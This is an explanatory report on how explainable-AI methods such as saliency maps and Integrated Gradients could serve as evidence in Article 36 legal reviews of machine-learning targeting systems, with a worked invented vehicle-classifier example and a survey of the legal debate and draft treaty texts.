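# Explainable AI as evidence in legal reviews of weapons that use machine learning

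## Legal reviews, targeting models and kinds of explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to show why a trained model gave a particular output. In an Article 36 review, a state checks, before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Explainable AI becomes relevant to these reviews when a trained model identifies targets, either inside a weapon or in software that advises the people who fire one. Engineers can measure how often such a model is right, but they usually cannot tell from the model itself why it was right, which makes it harder for a lawyer to foresee what it will do in a war.

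### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The article requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) treats a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, a means of warfare as other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method as the way a force uses either, such as high-altitude bombing or swarms of drones.

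The words "some or all" mean that a state must keep out of its arsenal anything it could never use lawfully, such as poison, and restrict anything it could use lawfully only under certain conditions. According to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a state need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost anything. A state that buys a weapon abroad must still do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government.

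More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, though both conduct reviews as a matter of policy. The United States has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law (law that binds states through their general practice, without a treaty). Some lawyers also base the duty on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect for" international humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, favour this route partly because Common Article 1 also covers existing weapons and continues to apply after a state fields them. Buchan accepts that it requires a review before fielding, but points out that it is narrower than Article 36 in other ways, since it does not apply during study and development and covers only humanitarian law.

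Far fewer states are known to conduct legal reviews than have promised to. Buchan cites a figure of fewer than 20 from a 2019 article, which may be out of date. In 2006, Lawand and colleagues had access to the published procedures of six states. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine: the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries (Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom). States usually classify their reviews, so some may conduct them without outsiders knowing. They have, however, become slightly more open about procedure. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a March 2025 meeting in Geneva at which government experts presented their national practices to one another.

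National reviews matter more because no international body inspects military AI, and no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is close. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

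### Who reviews, and what they see

Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. Here "the reviewer" means the lawyer or committee that makes the determination, together with technical advisers. In Belgium, a commission advises the Chief of Defence. It has six permanent members under a legal adviser, including a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology. In the Netherlands, a working group investigates, a commission approves its draft opinion, and the Minister of Defence makes a decision that binds the armed forces. Germany's steering group includes whichever branches of the defence ministry each case requires. Australia and the United States, as Lawand and colleagues described them, each gave the responsibility to a single official who consults experts. Buchan notes that even a commander in the field could in principle conduct a review with a legal adviser's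 help, but doubts that the two would have the technical knowledge to review AI.

These people mostly receive evidence suited to shells and missiles. The list by Lawand and colleagues starts with a full technical description of the weapon and the types of target it is meant for. It also includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism (including failure rates), the area the weapon covers, whether its effects can be limited to the target, and medical and environmental data. Germany requires much the same information, along with a statement of the risks that remain when soldiers use the weapon as intended. Belgium always requests the manufacturer's technical description and may run its own tests.

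A trained neural network is hard to describe usefully in such a file. Its failure rate is easy enough to report, but a full technical description would be a list of millions of numbers, which would satisfy the requirement even though the reviewer would learn almost nothing from it. Buchan says that reviewers don't need to be technologists but must understand the system well enough to follow how its developers trained and tested it. Private companies hold much of that knowledge. Goussac and Liivoja point out that trade secrets, liability concerns, classification and the state's own lack of expertise can each keep it from the reviewer, while the legal duty stays with the state.

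Software that only advises on targets may also need a legal review. Buchan discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human analysts check the suggestions, and officers decide whom or what to attack. Buchan still classes both systems as means of warfare because they help determine what the force attacks, while software that only helps an aircraft navigate would not count. This classification matters in practice because the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

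Three rules of humanitarian law matter most for a model that picks out targets:

- **Distinction**: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality**: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions**: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

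All three depend on circumstances, and the commander, who decides on an attack and answers for it, normally applies them. The reviewer considers whether the weapon would make it harder for the commander to comply. For distinction, that depends largely on what the targeting model responds to.

### How a targeting model learns

A targeting model is a trained model that detects, classifies or ranks possible targets. The simplest case is an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories. It receives an overhead photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 120,000 numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and typically sets negative sums to zero. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last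 layer produces a single number *z*, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts into a score between 0 and 1.

The weights start out random. Developers then feed in images that people have labelled, say 1 for a military vehicle and 0 for a civilian one, and compute a penalty for each score *p*. The usual penalty is −ln(*p*) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is 0. For an image of a military vehicle, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.30. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which to change each weight to lower the penalty. It moves every weight a small step in that direction, takes the next batch of images and repeats, often many thousands of times. Finally, the developers test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training.

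This procedure does not refer to what makes a vehicle a lawful target, because the penalty depends only on the score and the label. If tracks and a gun barrel help to lower the penalty, the weights will come to reflect them, but the weights may come to reflect the ground under the vehicle if that lowers the penalty just as well.

This would be easy to see in a small enough model. Suppose a toy model has only two inputs, *t*, which is 1 if the vehicle has tracks, and *g*, which is 1 if it stands on bare ground, and that training produced *z* = *t* + 6*g* − 3. A tracked vehicle on a road scores 0.12, and a farm truck on bare ground scores 0.95. One can find the fault without running the model, because the weight on bare ground is six times the weight on tracks.

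The weights of an image network contain all the information about how it reaches its scores, but they can't be read as reasons in this way. The network's inputs are pixels, and no single weight stands for tracks or for ground. A weight in the middle of the network multiplies the output of an internal unit, and what that unit responds to depends on thousands of earlier weights. The same unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and one recognisable pattern may be spread over many units. A weight's position in the list has no meaning either, because an engineer could swap two units in a layer, together with their connections, without changing any score.

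Lawyers call this the black-box problem. Buchan argues that without a sound technical explanation, a good record at telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". A network that gets thousands of test images right has certainly learned something, so "luck" is perhaps not quite the right word. But what it has learned may match the test images without matching the legal category. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) states that if nobody can explain how a system gets from input to output, it becomes difficult and perhaps impossible to assess its reliability and foresee the effects of using it. Goussac and Liivoja add that such systems can be brittle, doing worse when conditions differ from those in the training data, and that an enemy who has tampered with the training data can cause errors that ordinary tests would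 not reveal.

### An invented example

A simple, invented case will illustrate the technical questions. A classifier gives each overhead image a score from 0 to 1 for "military vehicle", and a score above a chosen cut-off counts as an alarm. In the training images, military vehicles were mostly on bare ground and civilian vehicles mostly on roads. The developers tested the classifier on 3,000 images of civilian vehicles, and it raised 6 false alarms.

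Six false alarms among 3,000 civilian vehicles is an error rate of 0.2 percent, which looks very good in a review file. But at least two quite different models could have produced it. One responds to the shape of the vehicle and misclassifies six unusual cases. The other responds only to the ground, and would also raise six false alarms if exactly six of the civilian vehicles stood on bare ground. The bare ground would then be a spurious cue, a feature that went with the right answer in training but does not make anything a lawful target. A trained network may well fall somewhere between these two models.

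Which model the state has bought makes no difference on the test images, but it matters when the state uses the classifier somewhere else. In a farming district where half the civilian vehicles park in dirt yards, the model that responds to shape might do about as well as before, but the one that responds to ground would flag roughly half of all civilian vehicles. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and tested and those in which it is used.

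Testers can tell the two models apart without an explanation by photographing civilian vehicles on bare ground and counting the alarms, but only if someone has thought of the ground as a possible cue. Images also differ in shadows, season, camera angle, compression and countless other ways, and no test programme can vary all of them. The case for explanations rests largely on the hope that they will help testers find the cue that matters.

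### Kinds of explanation

People use "explanation" to mean several things, and how useful an explanation is to a reviewer depends on which kind it is.

Explanations differ partly in how they are produced. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. One type is a feature attribution, which gives a number for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. When the input is an image, these numbers can be drawn over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. Another type is a concept-based explanation, which uses human ideas such as "tracks" or "bare ground" instead of pixels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also start from a trained network, but they try to work out what its internal parts compute and check their answers by changing those parts.

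An interpretable model, by contrast, is built so that people can follow its reasoning directly. The toy model with two inputs is an example. The explanation is the model itself, so the two cannot differ, which is a large advantage in a legal file. The advantage is smaller for photographs, because the system must first determine from the pixels whether there are tracks, and it usually uses another neural network to do so.

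Explanations also differ in scope. Some explain a single decision, such as why an image scored 0.93, while others describe the model's general behaviour, such as whether it relies on bare ground. An Article 36 review concerns a weapon's expected use, so the reviewer mainly needs general explanations. Most heat maps explain single decisions. A hundred of them are a sample of the model's behaviour, and whether that sample supports a general conclusion depends on how someone chose the images, as it does with test scores.

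The difference most likely to mislead a reviewer is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces the person who looks at it. Suppose the invented classifier responds to the ground, but a heat map of one of its decisions highlights the vehicle's tracks. The map is plausible but false, and a reviewer who accepts it is worse off than one who had no map. A map that highlighted the dirt beside the vehicle might be entirely faithful, even though it would look like a mistake in the explanation method. A reviewer can easily judge plausibility by eye, but can establish faithfulness only by testing the explanation against the model.

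Explanations also differ in who receives them and how much time that person has. A reviewer may have months, in which advisers can alter images, compare several explanation methods, order new tests and go back to the manufacturer. A commander, or an operator who runs or supervises the system, may have seconds and one screen. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported such a concern from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. The commander also faces a narrower question, whether to trust this alarm about this vehicle now. A heat map that would be one exhibit among hundreds in a review might be the only explanation the commander gets, with no time to check whether it is faithful.

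## What an explanation would have to prove in a review

An explanation of a targeting model could bear on several legal questions, and one that helps answer one question may be no use for another. If a reviewer asks a manufacturer to explain the model without specifying a legal question, the manufacturer can choose which one to address.

The most drastic question is whether the weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances. International humanitarian law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be controlled. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) mentions the M-87 Orkan, a rocket launcher that the Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague regarded as indiscriminate because nobody could have aimed it at specific targets in Zagreb. Few targeting models would fail this test, because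 even a poor classifier could be used in a desert where there are no civilians to endanger. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) reports that many experts do not consider autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves as long as some uses of them might be lawful. An explanation of the model will therefore rarely decide this question.

Identifying the particular circumstances in which use would be unlawful is usually harder. For the invented vehicle classifier, the reviewer would have to say whether the force may use it in the farming district, where the testers took no photographs. That requires predicting how the model will behave on images it has never processed.

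The reviewer must also consider what a commander will be able to foresee. The proportionality rule assumes that an attacker can anticipate civilian harm. A commander using a classifier cannot do this without knowing roughly when it makes errors, and most of that knowledge has to come from the people who tested and reviewed it.

After an attack, investigators may want to know why the system chose a particular target. States have a duty to stop violations from recurring and to prosecute the gravest ones, and Kwik and Van Engers point out that a user who knew nothing about how the system worked could claim that the result was unforeseeable. A review can weaken that defence. If the review file warns that the classifier reacts to bare ground, a commander who ignores the warning would struggle to make that claim. The reviewer can also insist that the system store its inputs and outputs. But an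 explanation of one past strike does little to help a state decide whether to adopt the weapon.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

Kwik and Van Engers accept that no rule of humanitarian law mentions opaque models, and argue from rules that assume foreseeability. They consider a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Developers cannot test a complex system in every situation it might meet, so if they don't know how it works, they cannot guarantee that it will perform as well in war as in testing. The commander then has to estimate civilian harm without knowing which features of the surroundings matter. If something goes wrong, the state may be unable to find the cause and so unable to prevent a repetition.

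Kwik and Van Engers are not quite clear about how far this argument goes. They first write only that "an argument could be made" that states cannot use fully opaque systems lawfully. A little later they treat it as clear that a state would break the law if it pursued performance and gave up all interpretability. The cautious version is easier to defend. They accept that the law does not demand perfect accuracy, and they cite the view that lawyers should judge a weapon by its overall performance, so that one malfunction does not make it unlawful. A well-tested opaque weapon could meet that standard. To rule this out, one would have to show that tests cannot establish overall performance in the conditions of war, which is plausible for a crowded city but much less so for the open sea.

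The argument also depends heavily on the word "fully". Kwik and Van Engers note that opacity comes in degrees, and they cite a suggestion that commanders would probably need to understand only how inputs affect outputs. A developer who has systematically varied the images and recorded the scores already knows some of this. Few systems that reach a serious review would be fully opaque in this sense, so the argument may apply to fewer weapons than it first appears to.

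Kwik and Van Engers conclude in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) that humanitarian law sets a minimum for performance and another for explainability, and that once a system meets both, performance takes priority. Suppose a state can choose among three classifiers. The most accurate is too opaque to meet the minimum for explainability, so the state must reject it. The other two meet both minimums, so the state should buy the more accurate of them, even if engineers understand the other better.

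There are two minimums because each protects something different. The Asser Institute (2024), in its summary of the chapter, explains that a weapon with lower performance is less reliable and makes more errors, while lower explainability makes it harder to hold users legally accountable. Once a weapon meets both minimums, prioritizing performance seems sensible, since civilians gain more from fewer errors than from fuller explanations of them. The minimum for explainability is hard to set because the guidelines are qualitative and there is no agreed scale for measuring explainability. Two reviewers could therefore accept the rule and still disagree about every model they assess.

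Buchan avoids some of this difficulty by placing the burden of proof on technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. Buchan suspects that a good test record without a technical explanation may be luck. If the experts fail to satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may find that the state cannot use the weapon lawfully at all.

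This suits Article 36, which requires the state to determine whether a weapon is lawful and does not tell it to presume that it is. It also makes the lack of an explanation a matter of degree, because a reviewer who understands less can impose tighter conditions. But Buchan's own example of a conditional approval does not depend on an explanation of the system. In it, tests show that an armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for commanders. This works because everyone already knows that speed, terrain and weather matter, but they may not have thought of bare ground.

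### What the test result proves

The classifier in the invented example raised 6 false alarms on 3,000 images of civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.2 percent. Another 3,000 images of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different number. If the true rate is *p* and the images are independent of one another, the probability of exactly *k* false alarms among *n* images is

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

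This formula gives the range of true rates under which a result of 6 would not be very surprising. The 95 percent interval runs from just over 0.07 percent to just over 0.43 percent. At the lower rate, there would be about 2.2 false alarms in 3,000 on average, and 6 or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. At the higher rate, the average would be about 13, and 6 or fewer would be equally rare.

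That is useful evidence, and it may be all a reviewer needs if the only question is how the classifier does on images like these. It is easy to misread, however. The false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent is the share of civilian vehicles that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. In a district with 20,000 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones, the classifier would raise about 40 false alarms (the interval gives 15 to 87) and at most 20 correct ones. With 40 false alarms, at least two alarms in three would be about civilian vehicles. For the rule of distinction, this proportion matters more than the rate in the file, and it depends on the district as much as on the model.

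The interval is also valid only if the 3,000 images are independent, which they may not be. Suppose they show only 500 vehicles, each photographed six times, and all the false alarms came from a single unusual van. The file would still record 6 false alarms in 3,000 images, but the testers would have found 1 misclassified vehicle among 500, and the interval for that runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 percent. A reviewer should ask how many different vehicles, places and days the images cover.

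The most important assumption is that the images in the test resemble those the classifier will meet in use. The interval allows for bad luck in drawing the sample, but not for a sample drawn from the wrong place. To see why this matters, let *q* be the share of civilian vehicles that stand on bare ground, *a* the false-alarm rate for those vehicles, and *b* the rate for all the others. The overall rate is then

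*r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If *q* was 0.002 in the test, the model that responds to shape (*a* = *b* = 0.002) and the one that responds only to the ground (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) both have *r* = 0.002. In the farming district, where *q* is 0.5, the second model's rate is 0.5, more than a hundred times the top of the interval. A larger test of the same kind would not have revealed this. With 300,000 images from the same places, the interval would narrow around 0.2 percent, and the reviewer would be more confident in a rate that does not apply to the farming district.

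### What an explanation could add

Salmanowitz wrote when DARPA, the US military's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of a large programme on explainable AI. Salmanowitz claimed that explanations would help people understand the "contours and limits" of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, though they would not improve that ability. Operators could run a system in simulations to see which cues it recognised, which it prioritised and how it responded to unfamiliar inputs. The debate could then move from whether anyone can predict the system's behaviour to whether its decisions are accurate enough.

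In the invented example, the "contours" are *a* and *b*. The file contains only *r*, and an explanation could give the reviewer a reason to believe one pair of values over the other. Testers might get the same hint more easily by looking at the six false alarms and noticing that all six vehicles stood on dirt, and they should do that first. But six photographs have many things in common, and a model that relies partly on the ground and partly on shadow or vehicle colour would leave a less obvious pattern.

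If the explanation indicates that the classifier relies on bare ground, the reviewer has a reason not to assume that the 0.2 percent figure holds in the farming district, and could forbid use there or order a test. A small test could be enough. If testers photograph 300 civilian vehicles on bare ground and the classifier raises no false alarms, the true rate for such vehicles is unlikely to be above 1 percent, because at that rate the chance of no errors in 300 images would be only about 5 percent. If it raises 290, the classifier is clearly unreliable for such vehicles, and the reviewer no longer has to rely on the explanation, which was useful for suggesting which photographs to take.

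Extending the result requires much more from the explanation. Suppose it indicates that the classifier relies on tracks and ignores the ground, and the reviewer would like to conclude that the rate in the farming district will also be about 0.2 percent. To support that conclusion, the explanation has to be faithful to the model, which many popular kinds are not guaranteed to be. It also has to hold for images in general, not just the few that someone chose to explain, and cover every relevant difference between the test and the district. For example, some harvesters run on tracks. A classifier that relies on tracks might flag them, making the reviewer's conclusion wrong even though the explanation was true.

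So an explanation can do more to stop a reviewer from relying on a test result than to support relying on it elsewhere. One well-confirmed spurious cue is enough reason not to rely on the result, but reassuring explanations can't rule out other such cues, however many there are. The harvester example is perhaps a little more encouraging, since a reviewer who knows that the model relies on tracks might think to ask which civilian vehicles have them.

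Salmanowitz's bolder proposal on proportionality and precautions is to let a weapon attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. If the explanation came from a separate method and did not match what the model computed, this safeguard would not check the actual basis for the attack. Salmanowitz acknowledges that the whole discussion depends on whether programmes such as DARPA's succeed. The legal argument still seems sound, but it concerns what good explanations would contribute, and a reviewer needs evidence that the explanations in the file are good.

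### Whether predictability is enough

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't in order to use it legally and ethically. Knowing why may help them learn this faster, but it isn't necessary, so Wood thinks supporters of explainability have picked the wrong property. Many autonomous weapons in service for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI and raise no question of explainability. Even an opaque system may be acceptable if its surroundings are simple. For example, DARPA has developed AI pilots for close-range air combat, and some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque, but Wood considers mistakes about targets much less likely in a fight between jets.

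Wood also argues against reviewing explanations before deployment for weapons that operate without human supervision. Even if the types of target are known in advance, the angle of approach, the temperature and the light are not, and any of these may affect what the model does. A set of explanations that covered every combination would be too long for anyone to use, and a shorter set would leave out combinations that might matter. Either way, Wood argues, the explanations would not be a useful check on the weapon's reliability.

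The number of conditions a classifier could face is a good argument against a file full of heat maps. If its developers list only five conditions, each with ten possible values, there are already 100,000 combinations. A reviewer with one explanation for each would be no better off than one with 100,000 test scores to read. Someone would have to summarise the explanations, and the summary could hide the fault.

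This objection has less force against a general explanation, such as "The score rises by 0.4 when the vehicle stands on bare ground." If that holds across a wide range of images, the reviewer doesn't need to go through each angle and temperature. The explanation is still incomplete, as Wood would expect. Wood is right that an incomplete explanation is not enough to certify a weapon, but it can be enough to refuse or restrict one.

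The two sides disagree less than their opposing conclusions suggest. Wood thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design systems and track down faults, and wants them used there as much as possible. Kwik and Van Engers also want interpretability during development, and think it unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse a model when lives are at stake. They cite the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They report that an important cause was the developers' failure to look properly for the system's weaknesses, which left the operators unaware of them too. The duty to review already applies during development, so a reviewer who asks what the engineers found when they looked for faults is using explanations at the stage where Wood says they help.

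The disagreement is over where predictability comes from. Wood thinks it comes largely from familiarity, and compares an opaque weapon to a dog trained for combat. The handler cannot know the dog's reasons but can learn to predict it better than an animal psychologist could. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, and doubts that a written description would help a stranger much. Familiarity may well work this way for someone who uses one system every day, but a reviewer has to decide before anyone has that experience in the conditions of war. Errors are also too rare for a handler to learn much from them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, a handler who watched the classifier assess 1,000 civilian vehicles would see about two mistakes. If the system then moved to the farming district, much of what the handler had learned might no longer apply.

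Wood also worries that explanations in the field could create false assurance, but that concerns commanders more than reviewers. For the review, the two sides can probably agree that the law requires predictability and that explanations are one source of it. Testers should sample the conditions of use directly where they can, and in those cases an explanation adds little. Explanations become more useful as the conditions become more varied and harder to reproduce.

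### Whether the enemy would benefit too

A force might object that if its own lawyers can predict a system, the enemy can too. An enemy who learned that the classifier responds to bare ground could park tanks on roads. The objection has some merit. Kwik and Van Engers note that designers may add some randomness, or let a system keep learning in the field, so that enemies cannot exploit fixed patterns. Both measures also make the system less predictable to its own users, and Kwik and Van Engers accept that a state may have to give them up and lose some versatility.

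The objection is less convincing than it seems, because the weakness exists whether or not anyone has explained it. An enemy can discover it by watching what the system attacks or by capturing a system and experimenting with it. A state that has avoided looking for weaknesses would then be the only side that didn't know. Such weaknesses could also harm civilians. Buchan warns that someone could alter a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. A reviewer has more reason to learn about a weakness if an enemy might exploit it.

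States can also classify explanations along with the rest of the review. The conditions that the reviewer passes on pose a more serious risk, because every unit told not to use the classifier near dirt yards learns where the system is weak. That is a reason to word and distribute conditions carefully, whether or not testers used an explanation to find the weakness.

Randomness is also not always a problem for a reviewer. If a drone chooses its route at random, the enemy cannot predict where it will fly, but the reviewer can still establish how often it misidentifies vehicles. Random variation in the cut-off for an alarm would be much harder to justify, because some civilian vehicles would be flagged on one day and not on another.

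### What official texts ask for

Several official texts call for something like explainability, though not always for explanations of a model. Wood notes that both the US Department of Defense and the ICRC treat it as relevant to the development and use of AI in weapons. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, systems should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and how it was developed, and that methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. A state could do all of this for a neural network and still not know what the network responds to. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. Whoever applies the principle largely decides what counts as appropriate.

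The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This recommendation goes further, because it would make a lack of understanding a ground for prohibition. But it refers to the weapon's effects, and one can often explain an effect, such as why a missile hit a barn, without being able to explain how the network computed its score. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the elements of a draft then under negotiation in Geneva and to add others. The two additions it highlighted were a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

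States came closest to agreeing on the word "explainable" in the "rolling text" drafted in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's chair revised the text after each round of talks, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. One earlier version, as Human Rights Watch quoted it in January 2026, called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

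The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not contain that wording. It says instead that states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A separate paragraph would prohibit use if the effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The draft also calls for legal reviews, for "understandable human-machine interfaces", and for testing, realistic simulations, guidance and training to ensure that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. Wood could accept nearly all of this, since a state could comply with a weapon whose behaviour was predictable but unexplained.

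Human Rights Watch asked for the deleted paragraph to be restored, arguing that human control is not meaningful without those qualities. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that others at a consultation that month also regretted the loss of the language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The chair said that the section had been streamlined to avoid duplication, though that may not have been the reason for this cut. "Predictable" overlaps with "anticipated", but "explainable" and "traceable" have no close equivalent in the new paragraph, so removing them changed the substance.

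Later negotiations moved on to more basic disagreements. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that at the March 2026 session the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July and a revised version at the last session. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. In it, the chair told delegates that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. He did not mention explainability. His summary was short, so the word may still appear in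 the report, but Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Review Conference ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

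## How heat maps and feature attributions are computed

A feature attribution divides the credit for one of a network's scores among the parts of the input that produced it. Researchers published most of the standard methods between 2013 and 2018, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, is still organised largely around them. Some methods need the network's weights, while others need only its scores for altered copies of the input. A reviewer whose supplier treats the weights as a trade secret may be limited to the second kind.

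Below, *f*(*x*) is the score the model gives an image *x*, and *x*ᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image, such as the amount of red in one pixel.

### Gradients

The simplest attribution reuses the calculus from training, but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient,

∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used gradients to make saliency maps in 2013. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes their method as approximating the network near the image with a linear formula whose weights are the gradients. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and whoever runs it needs either the network's weights or software that returns gradients.

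A gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of very small changes. In the toy model from the first section, where *z* = *t* + 6*g* − 3, a farm truck on bare ground scores 0.95 and would score 0.05 without the bare ground. Yet the gradient for *g* at that point is only 0.27, because the score is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which the score rises from 0 to 1 but the gradient at the end is exactly zero. A gradient map can therefore be faint over the cue that produced the alarm.

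Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a route. It starts from a baseline image *x*′, which is meant to contain nothing to detect and is often plain black. A program blends the baseline gradually into the real image and computes the gradients at each stage. The attribution for *x*ᵢ is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*,

where *α* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The integral is the average gradient along the route, and the difference in front is how far that pixel value moved. The result shows how much each pixel contributed to the change in score between the baseline and the image. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 stages usually give the integral to within 5 percent, so the method costs 20 to 300 times as much as a plain gradient and needs the same access.

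Integrated Gradients has a useful property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

It holds because each small step along the route changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel. Adding up these score changes gives the whole change. For a tracked vehicle on bare ground, the toy model's score rises from 0.05 at the baseline (*t* = *g* = 0) to 0.98. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.13 of this rise to the tracks and 0.80 to the ground, for a total of 0.93. The two attributions have the same one-to-six ratio as the weights.

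A reviewer's adviser can use completeness to check a manufacturer's arithmetic. If the attributions don't add up to the change in score, the calculation probably used too few stages. But a correct total does not prove that it has been divided correctly among the attributions. Sarpong and Commey point out that any smooth route from the baseline to the image gives the same total, but the choice of route can change how it is divided.

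### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a layer inside the network instead of from the pixels. Many image networks are convolutional, which means that they slide small grids of weights across the image. Each grid produces a feature map, a coarse picture of where some pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layers, these patterns may correspond to parts of objects. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, let *n* be the number of positions in the map, and let *z* again be the network's output before it becomes a score between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight,

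*α*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

which is the average effect on *z* of raising that map's values. It then combines the maps:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

The result, *L*, shows roughly where the network detected patterns that raise the score. Calculating *L* takes very little compute, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it requires access to an internal layer.

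The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. When it is stretched over one of the 200-by-200-pixel images in the running example, each cell is about 14 pixels wide. If a pixel represents 30 centimetres on the ground, each cell is about 4.3 metres wide, roughly the length of a car. A reviewer could not tell from a bright patch over the vehicle whether the network responded to the vehicle or to the dirt immediately around it. Software usually smooths the cells when it enlarges the map, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

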